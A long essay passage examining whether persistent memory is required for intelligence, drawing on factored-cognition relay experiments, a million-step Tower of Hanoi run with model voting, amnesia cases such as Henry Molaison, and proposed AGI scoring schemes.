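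But this recalculation changes what he does at both exits, and he is only at one of them. Suppose instead that he treats his probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3. If he is at the first exit and continues, his expected payoff is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the best plan is always stable in this way if one treats the driver at different moments as separate decision makers. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, go further and deny that there is a paradox. On either view, the driver can forget where he is and still reason consistently about what to do.

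Isbell instead interpreted the forgetful agent in such problems as an organization whose members share the same interests but act at different times and can't tell one another everything. Each follows simple instructions without knowing what the others have seen. Researchers have since tried this arrangement with real people.

### Ten minutes each

In *Factored Cognition*, the research organization Ought uses the title phrase to mean breaking difficult reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought wanted to know what a group of people can accomplish if each has only minimal context. Part of its motive was AI safety, because people could check a system's work more easily if the work consisted of small steps that each made sense alone.

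*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an experiment from the autumn of 2018. Programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and code. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over to someone who had not seen the problem before. Players passed on only their code and a shared document for notes. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem.

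The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. But 48 hours is only 288 turns, so the average problem got about seven turns, or 72 minutes, which might not have been enough for one person working without interruption. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. They conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for players with no practice at it, and Goldhaber later said the experiment had settled little about the larger question.

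The experiment was more informative about how work gets lost between people. The longest chain had 41 players. Early on, someone wrote a line of code that handled a number's first digit wrongly, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that. Another group got within about a hundred-millionth of the right answer after 13 attempts, but Project Euler only accepts exact answers.

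One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which someone can do without knowing what the primes are for. Players gradually learned to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns just tidying up.

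A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so it would not have the players' main difficulty. The relay limited people's time more than their access to information, since anyone who read fast enough could see the full record. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) removed access to the full text. Experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and made true and false claims about them. For each claim, they built a small argument from subclaims and short supporting quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and never the review. A claim counted as false if the judges found any step implausible.

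Judges did no better than chance without an argument to look at. The procedure classified 65 percent of claims correctly when arguments had one layer of quotations, and 69 percent when they also had subclaims. Both figures use the most favourable rules for combining the judges' answers, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Under two other rules, arguments with subclaims gave 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their answers.

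Many mistakes happened because the relevant context wouldn't fit into a short quotation. In one case, an expert argued for the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting the reviewer's descriptions of them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who read the whole review could tell that the activists were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert couldn't fit it into a 200-character quotation. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that an argument lacked a crucial piece of evidence. More judges wouldn't necessarily help, because they would all be missing the same information.

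### Errors that multiply

If every handover can introduce a mistake, a long enough chain seems bound to fail. LeCun makes this argument about language models, with tokens in place of workers. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

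P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. LeCun concludes that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because a token in the middle of a common phrase is almost certain to be right, and a model that has misread a question may get everything after that wrong. When errors cluster in this way, long answers are more likely to be correct than the formula implies. For example, ten answers of 100 tokens each might contain ten wrong tokens in total. If the errors are independent, fewer than four of the answers will be free of errors on average, but if all ten errors are in the same answer, the other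 nine will be correct.

The argument also assumes that an error is final. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice a wrong sum and correct it before it gives the answer. Counting a token as an error only if it makes a correct answer impossible would avoid this problem, but then *e* may be tiny, and there is no reason for it to stay the same from one token to the next. The chance of a correct answer would fall towards zero only if the sum of these risks over all the tokens grew without limit as the answer got longer, and the slides don't show that it does.

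The same reasoning would apply to anything that works in steps. An author who makes a mistake on one page in 50 has less than a 0.3 percent chance of writing 300 pages without one, but authors reread and correct their drafts. Reliability over many steps depends on whether a system can catch its errors faster than it makes them.

Still, some evidence supports the argument. Earlier tests used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models in 2025 usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and beyond that their success rate dropped to zero. A single error spoils a solution, and the models made errors too often to complete the longer ones.

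### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) attempted the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. They made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no record of earlier moves. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.

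The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. As in the corridor, a worker therefore needs only one bit from the past, which records whether the smallest disk has just moved. The position of the disks provides the rest of the information.

To catch errors, the software asked for each move several times, counted the answers as votes, and accepted the first move to lead every other by a set number of votes, *k*. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree on the same move. Swapping the right and wrong votes turns any sequence in which the right move wins into one in which the wrong move wins. The winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the right move wins (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as often as the wrong one. At 99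 percent accuracy, the ratio is 99 to 1 for a lead of one vote and 99² to 1 for a lead of two.

The chance of getting all *s* steps right is then

P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For 20 disks and 99 percent accuracy per vote, it comes out as follows:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Wrong moves to expect in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
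| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

With a required lead of one vote, the first answer wins, so the first row is LeCun's formula with moves in place of tokens. His exponential decline still applies with a larger lead, because the software has to get every step right. But each extra vote of lead makes an error at any one step about 99 times rarer and adds only about one call per step, so the number of votes per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

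In practice GPT-4.1 mini was over 99 percent accurate, with errors in roughly one in a thousand of its shorter answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three votes would give a 95 percent chance of success, and the run finished without a wrong move. Their shortest sample answer is 256 tokens long, so the whole run probably took at least 800 million tokens. Although LeCun could reasonably reply that voting is itself a redesign of the system, the model at its centre still produces text one token at a time, which he had argued was the problem.

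Voting works only if the errors at a step are mostly independent. If the model had a 60 percent chance of making the same wrong move at some step, requiring a larger lead would make that move more likely to win. The correct move would win 23 percent of the time with a required lead of three votes and 16 percent with a lead of four. The results of a preliminary check were encouraging. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never made an error at the same step in both runs.

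In the full run, some steps had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top of a stack instead of disk 2. They reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or had the wrong format, which wasted little computation because each answer covered only one move. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, and in some of them the model kept repeating itself after an early mistake.

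In the relay, by contrast, all 41 players in the longest chain inherited the same code. They had no independent version to compare it with, so a wrong line could survive as long as nobody noticed it. Several people writing the same small function separately might have exposed the error.

### When nobody has divided up the task

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model its strategy and told it what counted as a step. They distinguish between carrying out a plan (execution) and coming up with one (insight), and the million-step run tested only execution. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle instantly, and say they chose the puzzle to find out how far a chain of model calls can extend. The run therefore shows that a long task doesn't require a worker that remembers all of it, but not that the chain as a whole was doing anything very intelligent.

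The puzzle is also unusually easy to pass from one agent to another. A list of disks on three pegs fully describes its state, and every step has one right answer, so the software can count votes by checking whether the answers match. Most work isn't like this. In Ought's experiment, the relevant context was the tone and detail of a whole review, which no short description could fully convey. Two good plans for a research project might share hardly any words, so someone or something would have to judge whether they were the same plan, and that judgement could also be wrong.

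Dividing a task too coarsely also means that voting needs many more answers. If each worker has to make 100 moves at 99 percent accuracy, only 37 percent of the answers will be entirely correct. With 1,000 moves each, that share falls to about one in 23,000, and the software would have to collect an enormous number of answers before any of them agreed. The method needs steps small enough that the right answer is common and no wrong answer is more common.

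One way around this is to have models divide up the task as well. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini multiply large numbers without giving it a procedure. In some calls, the model proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals. The software repeated this for each part, up to a fixed depth, and used further calls to solve the smallest parts and combine the results. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95 percent of six-digit ones, well above what the same model managed alone.

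This is a step beyond the puzzle, but people have known for centuries how to break multiplication into parts, and the model's training data contains many examples. For a new scientific problem, finding the right parts may take most of the effort. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems are impossible to divide into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

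## What people with severe amnesia show

In the million-step run, each call to the model had so little to do that it needed hardly any intelligence to succeed. People with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories after an injury or illness, are a better test, because many of them still talk, joke and solve problems much as they did before. Their cases suggest a short argument:

1. People with severe anterograde amnesia cannot form new persistent memories.
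2. They are intelligent.
3. So persistent memory is not a constitutive requirement for intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. People with severe amnesia keep much of what they learned before the damage, so "persistent memory" has to mean the ability to retain something new, as it does in the complaint about language models.

### Henry Molaison

The best-studied patient is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his severe epilepsy. Molaison had fewer seizures afterwards, but he no longer recognized the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that he once ate lunch in front of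 Milner and half an hour later couldn't remember having eaten.

H.M.'s intelligence scores rose after his operation. On the Wechsler test, where the average is 100, he scored 104 shortly before the operation, 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962. In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) suggest that he improved because he was having fewer small seizures. He had once had as many as 12 in a two-hour test session. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, he still scored 112 in his early seventies.

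Other patients have the same gap between intelligence and memory. Scoville performed a similar operation on D.C., a 47-year-old doctor with schizophrenia. D.C. told Milner that he had arrived at the hospital the night before, although he had been there for six weeks. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* gives scores for three adults who developed amnesia after their brains got too little oxygen. The scores come from different editions of the tests, but the average score on each edition is 100.

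| Patient | Intelligence score | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| Molaison (1962) | 118 | 64 |
| D.C. (1956) | 122 | 70 |
| Patient 2363 | 98 | 73 |
| Patient 2563 | 94 | 63 |
| Patient 1846 | 84 | 57 |

However, intelligence tests can miss serious brain damage. *Hebb and Cattell* describes K.M., who lost the front part of both frontal lobes in an operation for epilepsy. His score rose from 83 to 94, and the psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield concluded that the tests of the time couldn't detect the operation's effects. More than 20 years later, a card-sorting test did detect a problem. In this test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. K.M. kept using rules that no longer worked. Molaison completed all six stages in 1962 and made unusually few errors of this kind.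 Milner and colleagues think his amnesia probably helped, because he quickly forgot a rule once it stopped working. At the end, he believed he had used the same rule throughout.

The second premise is harder to defend if intelligence is defined mainly by how efficiently a system learns, as in Chollet's definition. In 1960 Molaison tried to learn a route through a maze with 28 choice points, which people of similar age and intelligence master in fewer than 25 attempts. He made 215 attempts over three days and didn't improve. On Chollet's measure he was very poor at the maze, though good at card sorting, where the last few answers contain all the information a person needs. But this measure comes in degrees, and it would be strange to define intelligence so that a man who could rephrase complicated sentences and understand jokes that depend on a double meaning had none at all.

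The first premise isn't strictly true of Molaison either. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the usual conclusion that skill and factual knowledge are separate, because the examiners told Molaison what to do at every session, so he always had the relevant facts when he needed them. He also learned a few facts permanently. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved to after his operation and lived in for eight years, and he knew of President Kennedy's assassination. When Milner and colleagues shortened the maze to a very short path, he learned it after 155 attempts and still did better than a beginner six days after his previous session.

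The lasting memories Molaison did form can hardly explain how he solved the problems on intelligence tests. He acquired those memories through hundreds of attempts or years in the same house, while a test problem takes at most a few minutes. His case therefore gives little support to the view that intelligence requires a small amount of persistent memory and that he had enough. Persistent memory is a practical requirement for living independently, though, and for that he had too little. Milner and colleagues describe him, 14 years after the operation, as "totally incapable of looking after himself". He spent his weekdays mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays at a rehabilitation centre, and after six months he couldn't describe the job.

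### Clive Wearing and Kent Cochrane

Clive Wearing, an English musician, developed amnesia in 1985 after a herpes virus infected his brain. Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, gives his memory span as a few seconds, and Rathbone (2009) gives it as a couple of minutes at most. Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur (1995), in *Dense amnesia in a professional musician following Herpes simplex virus encephalitis*, add that he had trouble with facts as well as events, and that he believed he had just woken up. He probably comes closer than Molaison to having no persistent memory. But Sacks singles out Wearing's music as the ability left intact. Wearing had practised it for decades, and playing the piano is weaker evidence of reasoning than the tests Molaison took.

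Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known as K.C., lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981, along with tissue in several other parts of the brain. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, his general intellect, language and working memory remained intact, and he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. But he could no longer relive events from any period of his life. Old memories of events therefore cannot explain why Cochrane remained intelligent, as they might for Molaison, who could still talk about his schooldays.

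### People who never had a normal memory

All three men had normal memories until they were adults. A critic can say that they still relied on the vocabulary, arithmetic and habits of thought they had acquired before the damage. If so, an adult can stay intelligent after losing the ability to retain new information, but nobody could become intelligent without that ability.

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with what is now called developmental amnesia, caused by early damage to the hippocampus. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* gives their ages at injury as birth, four and nine, while *Slowly learned but not forgotten* reports that two of them were injured at birth. Their hippocampi were 43 to 61 percent of normal size, and they had severe difficulty remembering events, on tests and in everyday life. Yet when the researchers tested them in their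 teens and early twenties, their intelligence, literacy and general knowledge were normal.

One of the three, whom researchers call Jon, took part in many later studies. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he had a verbal IQ of 108, went to a normal school until he was 18 and worked as a gardener's assistant.

His history fits the general pattern described in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*. These children learn to walk and talk on time, and then to read, write and use numbers. Their families notice a problem when they lose their belongings, fail to deliver messages and can't remember birthday parties or what a lesson was about. Later on, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, they can't become as independent as others their age and depend heavily on relatives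 and teachers.

It is unclear how much of the hippocampus still works in these patients. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* mentions a suggestion that a hippocampus that has lost about 40 percent of its volume has probably lost nearly all its neurons. But in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) found that the remaining part of Jon's hippocampus was active in brain scans and that he could still recognize some things he had seen before.

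Even so, these children formed too few memories of particular events for those memories to explain their intelligence. But they did learn facts, and someone who still knows what a word means a year after learning it has a persistent memory. Developmental amnesia is therefore an answer to the critic about memory for events, but not about persistent memory in general.

Some patients learn facts much less well than Jon. *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition* describes C.C., who developed amnesia at age 10 after his brain was deprived of oxygen. Five years later, his vocabulary had grown, but far less than it should have. His brain damage extended well beyond the hippocampus, which may explain why he did worse.

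A child who retained nothing would presumably never learn to speak, so no clinical case is likely to show a person becoming intelligent without any persistent memory. But a language model in use has already been trained, and its weights contain what it learned, just as Molaison already knew English and arithmetic in 1953. If he was intelligent when he used old knowledge to solve a puzzle in 1962, it is hard to see why relying on old knowledge should count against a model.

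### What else amnesia impairs

Amnesia can impair imagination as well as recall. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. *From memory to prospection* recounts that some patients could picture only the sky, while people without amnesia described the place in detail. The patients mainly struggled to fit the parts together into one coherent space. Researchers never formally tested Molaison in this way, but when someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

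*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* sets out two explanations for why amnesia might impair imagination. The first is that the hippocampus puts together both remembered and imagined scenes, so damage to it disrupts both. The second is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, which patients can't do if they can't retrieve those details. Only the second explanation gives a reason to expect poor imagination in an AI system that lacks memories of events but has no damaged hippocampus.

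Some people with amnesia, however, can imagine new scenes normally. Maguire and colleagues describe one of them, P01, who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi. He fell ill while studying for a doctorate and later had to give it up because of his memory. *The effect of hippocampal damage in children on recalling the past* found the same ability in a group of children and suggests that they may have built their scenes from factual knowledge. Someone who knows that beaches have sand, palm trees and waves can describe one without picturing it. Amnesic adults sometimes do this too, and say they can't see the scene in their mind.

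The results also depend on the kind of imagination tested. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) tested whether patients could work out how events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as people without amnesia, even though they had to take a sequence of events apart, change it and find a plausible alternative.

Creative thinking seems to be more vulnerable. Melissa Duff and colleagues reported in 2013 that patients with hippocampal amnesia did worse on tests of creativity. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* suggests that this is because creativity requires rapidly combining existing ideas in new ways, which the hippocampus helps people do. If creativity is part of intelligence, these patients have lost some of their intelligence. That weakens the second premise a little, but the argument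 only requires that they are still intelligent.

### Working memory and reasoning

These patients lost much of their persistent memory but could still hold information for a short time. Scoville and Milner found that their three most severely affected patients could keep a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but forgot it as soon as they turned to something else. Molaison could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, rather low for someone of his intelligence. P.B., a civil engineer with a similar amnesia, could repeat nine forwards and seven backwards, and did complicated mental arithmetic quickly.

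Some researchers doubt that amnesia leaves working memory entirely intact. Molaison did badly when asked to find a shape hidden in a tangle of lines. Milner and colleagues wondered whether holding one figure in mind while examining another had overloaded his short-term memory, though he might have had the same trouble before the operation. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* says only that working memory "initially seemed" intact in such patients. Eichenbaum (2013), in *What H.M. Taught Us*, reviews the challenges and concludes that the original finding of intact working memory is still sound.

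In the general population, people with more working memory capacity tend to be better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, an ability psychologists call fluid intelligence. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory capacity and intelligence across many studies, which means the two measures share about 23 percent of their variation (0.48 squared). A single test is a noisy measure, however. When researchers give several tests of each ability and extract what those tests share, the correlation is much higher, and in some studies close to 1. Some have therefore suggested that working memory and general intelligence are the same thing, but the average correlation is below 1 even with this method.

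Psychologists also disagree about why working memory capacity and fluid intelligence go together. According to the capacity hypothesis, people reason less well when they can't keep enough information in mind at once. If so, we might expect capacity to matter most on difficult problems. Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014) found this pattern on Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a design. But Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) showed that this pattern can't be used to test the hypothesis. They simulated three models in which limited capacity does hold back reasoning, and found that the correlation between capacity and performance could rise, fall or stay level as problems demanded more capacity. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) argue from an experiment that fluid intelligence is much more than working memory capacity.

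Reasoning in several steps, as in the example of the five cups, requires somewhere to hold the intermediate results. This is a better reason to think intelligence requires working memory than even a perfect correlation would be, because two things can always occur together without one being part of the other. The same argument doesn't apply to persistent memory, because the intermediate results can be discarded once the problem is solved.

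### The *Memento* comparison

In Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), Leonard Shelby remembers his life up to a violent attack but can't form new memories after it. He uses notes, Polaroid photographs and tattoos to tell his later self what he has found out. In *Memento and Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares him to a language model, which retains what it learned before its training stopped and afterwards has only the text it is given.

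Barak asked ChatGPT, whose training data ended in 2021, for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final. It wrote verses about a roaring crowd that could have described any match. He then had it summarize the Wikipedia article on the final and put the summary into a new request as a "memento", which served the same purpose as Shelby's Polaroids. The new poem included Argentina's win over France on penalties.

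Barak thinks the model has one large advantage over Shelby, who can't undo what he did because of a mistaken belief. Software can have a model check a draft before anyone acts on it. When Barak asked ChatGPT to prove that there are finitely many primes, it went along with the false claim. He then had it list the questions its answer depended on, looked them up, and gave it summaries of what he found. This time ChatGPT replied that no such proof is possible because there are infinitely many primes.

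The comparison works well for facts. Both Shelby and the model have a large stock of general knowledge that stops at a certain date, and both need notes for anything later. It works less well for events, because Shelby remembers his life before the attack, while a model's training gives it knowledge of the world but no past of its own to recall. Cochrane is a closer match because he kept his general knowledge but lost his memories of events.

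Language models also differ from people with amnesia in working memory, and forget much less within a single conversation. Molaison could hold about six digits and lost them when his attention shifted. The version of ChatGPT in Barak's article could take in about 1,500 words, and current models can take in whole books. A change of subject doesn't remove anything from a model's context.

A language model can be more forgetful between conversations than Molaison was between sessions, because he got better at tracing the star from one day to the next. Without further training or saved notes, a model would start the next conversation no better at a task, however many times it had done it. Even with a note about what had worked, it would have to reread the note each time, much as Molaison needed to hear his instructions at every session.

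## Whether lasting learning is part of general intelligence

Molaison remained intelligent although he could form very few new memories. But many claims about AI concern general or human-level intelligence, and most adults can keep learning all their lives. So someone can accept the argument from amnesia and still hold that a machine has to keep learning to count as AGI.

### What LeCun and Chollet ask for

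LeCun is probably the best-known researcher who treats persistent memory as part of intelligence. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he named understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning as four essential characteristics of intelligent beings, including animals. He said language models have none of these, or only primitive forms of them.

The slides for LeCun's Harvard lecture that month contain a slightly different list, of what he wants from advanced machine intelligence: models of the world learned through the senses, persistent memory, the ability to plan actions, and controllability and safety. The last item can't be part of what intelligence is, since many intelligent people are neither. The list reads more like a product specification. Memory is a practical requirement for such a product, because LeCun expects people to use AI assistants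 for everything they do with computers, and an assistant that forgot its user's preferences every evening would be a poor one. In the interview he goes further, but putting memory on a list of characteristics doesn't establish that a being with the other three would lack intelligence.

Chollet's definition seems to make a stronger case, because it equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring skills. Leaving out the terms that weight different tasks and training histories, his formula is

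intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)].

Generalization difficulty is roughly how much of the solution goes beyond what the system has already seen. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill level at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. The first gets a much higher score.

Chollet's formula doesn't count how well a system plays a game a week after learning it. A system that learned the game in one session and forgot it at the end would get the same score as one that never forgot it. His definition therefore requires a system to learn, but not to retain what it learned. Language models do badly on it because they start with an enormous amount of built-in knowledge, not because they forget. A model trained on thousands of pages about card games gets less credit for playing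 a new one well.

### A worker who never improves

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the practical argument in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to do small jobs, such as tidying up transcripts, and rated their work five out of ten. A new employee might start at the same level but would learn his preferences and notice their own mistakes, while the model would not have improved months later.

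Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves. The teacher writes notes on what went wrong and gives them to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student learns to play, however good the notes become. The relay programmers had a similar problem, although each already knew how to program.

How much lasting learning matters depends on the length of the job. Suppose a model gets 75 percent of its tasks right and doesn't improve. A new employee starts at 60 percent but makes 10 percent fewer errors each month than the month before. The employee overtakes the model in the fifth month and gets about 97 percent right after two years. An employer would do better with the model for a week's work but with the employee for two years' work. If the model got 99 percent right, the employee would need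 about three years to catch up.

Developers also replace models with better versions, which has no equivalent for an individual employee. They could in principle transfer what one copy of a model has learned to every other copy, while an employee's knowledge leaves with them when they resign. Neither point fully answers Patel, because a new release may be better at mathematics and still have no information about how he likes his transcripts.

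His argument therefore establishes only that lasting learning is a practical requirement for long jobs. Someone who does well filling in for a week at each of a dozen different offices has shown a great deal of general ability without staying anywhere long enough to improve.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors, is the most detailed attempt to build lasting memory into a definition. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

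| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. To test it, an examiner gives the system some information, exposes it to 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then questions it in a new session with external tools switched off. Four of the ten points are for linking items, such as a face and a name or a user and their preference for the Oxford comma. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall of details such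 as a phone number or a limerick. A model with fixed weights and no notes cannot pass any part of this test. The paper gives scores only for these two models, both well behind the best systems of 2026.

Nearly all these points are for retaining information. One point is for procedures, but the system only has to carry out steps that someone taught it, such as a way of cleaning up a dataset. No item tests whether it improves with practice. A system could get full marks by perfectly recording everything people told it, yet still make the same mistakes in its hundredth transcript as in its first. Molaison's progress at tracing the star would have earned no points. The test therefore leaves out much of what Patel complains about.

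The battery does test learning from feedback, but counts it as reasoning. The task is the card-sorting test that K.M. failed and Molaison did well on. It's worth one point, which GPT-5 didn't get. A lack of persistent memory can't explain GPT-5's failure, because all the feedback comes within one session.

### How much a zero should count

The ten scores are weighted equally, so a system that can't store anything new loses 10 points, the same as one that is very slow. Yet the paper also compares a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is hard to reconcile with averaging the scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge the problem. They write that a system with a score of 90 and no storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores instead of only the total.

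Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that strengths can't prop up so easily. If a system has *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, its generalized mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 at *p* = 1, 30 at *p* = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 18 at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. The 58 is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the paper.

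These figures depend heavily on how a score of zero is handled. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores were, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If he had counted its memory storage as 1 percent instead, a difference nobody could detect in practice, the mean would have been about 39.

Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because the designers could have raised or lowered the scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

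In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all abilities equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything can't build on experience, and so is "missing something constitutive". He sees intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that hold them together, much as shared ancestry and breeding hold together the traits of a species. On this view, abilities that support many others should count for more.

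But the sample weights he proposes give storage only 7 percent, less than it had before. Applied to the published scores, they raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 64. Storage gets a low weight because he bases the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence among people. Nearly everyone in such studies can form new memories, so the correlations reflect differences between better and worse memories, not the effect of lacking the ability. The amnesia patients did lack it, and their intelligence scores held up well.

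Reynolds also complains that developers test a system only once. He imagines a model that gets 70 percent on a reasoning test and, a day later in a new session, only 30 percent on similar problems. This could happen if the model had relied on examples earlier in its context. But if the ability was in its weights, the model would do about as well the next day, because frozen weights keep a model from losing old skills as well as from gaining new ones.

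Another objection is that the storage test excludes the tools real systems use to remember. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls GPT-5's score of zero without them unsurprising. The post also points out that the definition could mean either that some AGIs would score 100 percent on the test or that all of them would. The second claim is much stronger, because it rules out a system that reaches the same results another way, such as by looking up its own notes.

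Hendrycks and his co-authors call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover a weakness in this way. Whether the label is fair depends on what the test is for. An examiner testing someone's memory would take away their notebook, but an employer who wants to know whether that person can keep track of 50 clients has no reason to.

### The argument that AGI is already here

In their *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from what current models can do. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the Comment on the philosophy site Daily Nous. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think there are clear cases on either side,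 such as humans and pocket calculators.

Chen and his colleagues then argue for using the same standard for machines as for people. We infer other people's intelligence from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and his colleagues grade the evidence for models by level, and say that models have gone beyond conversation that passes a Turing test and now do work comparable to that of human experts. Since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, they conclude that we should credit the models too.

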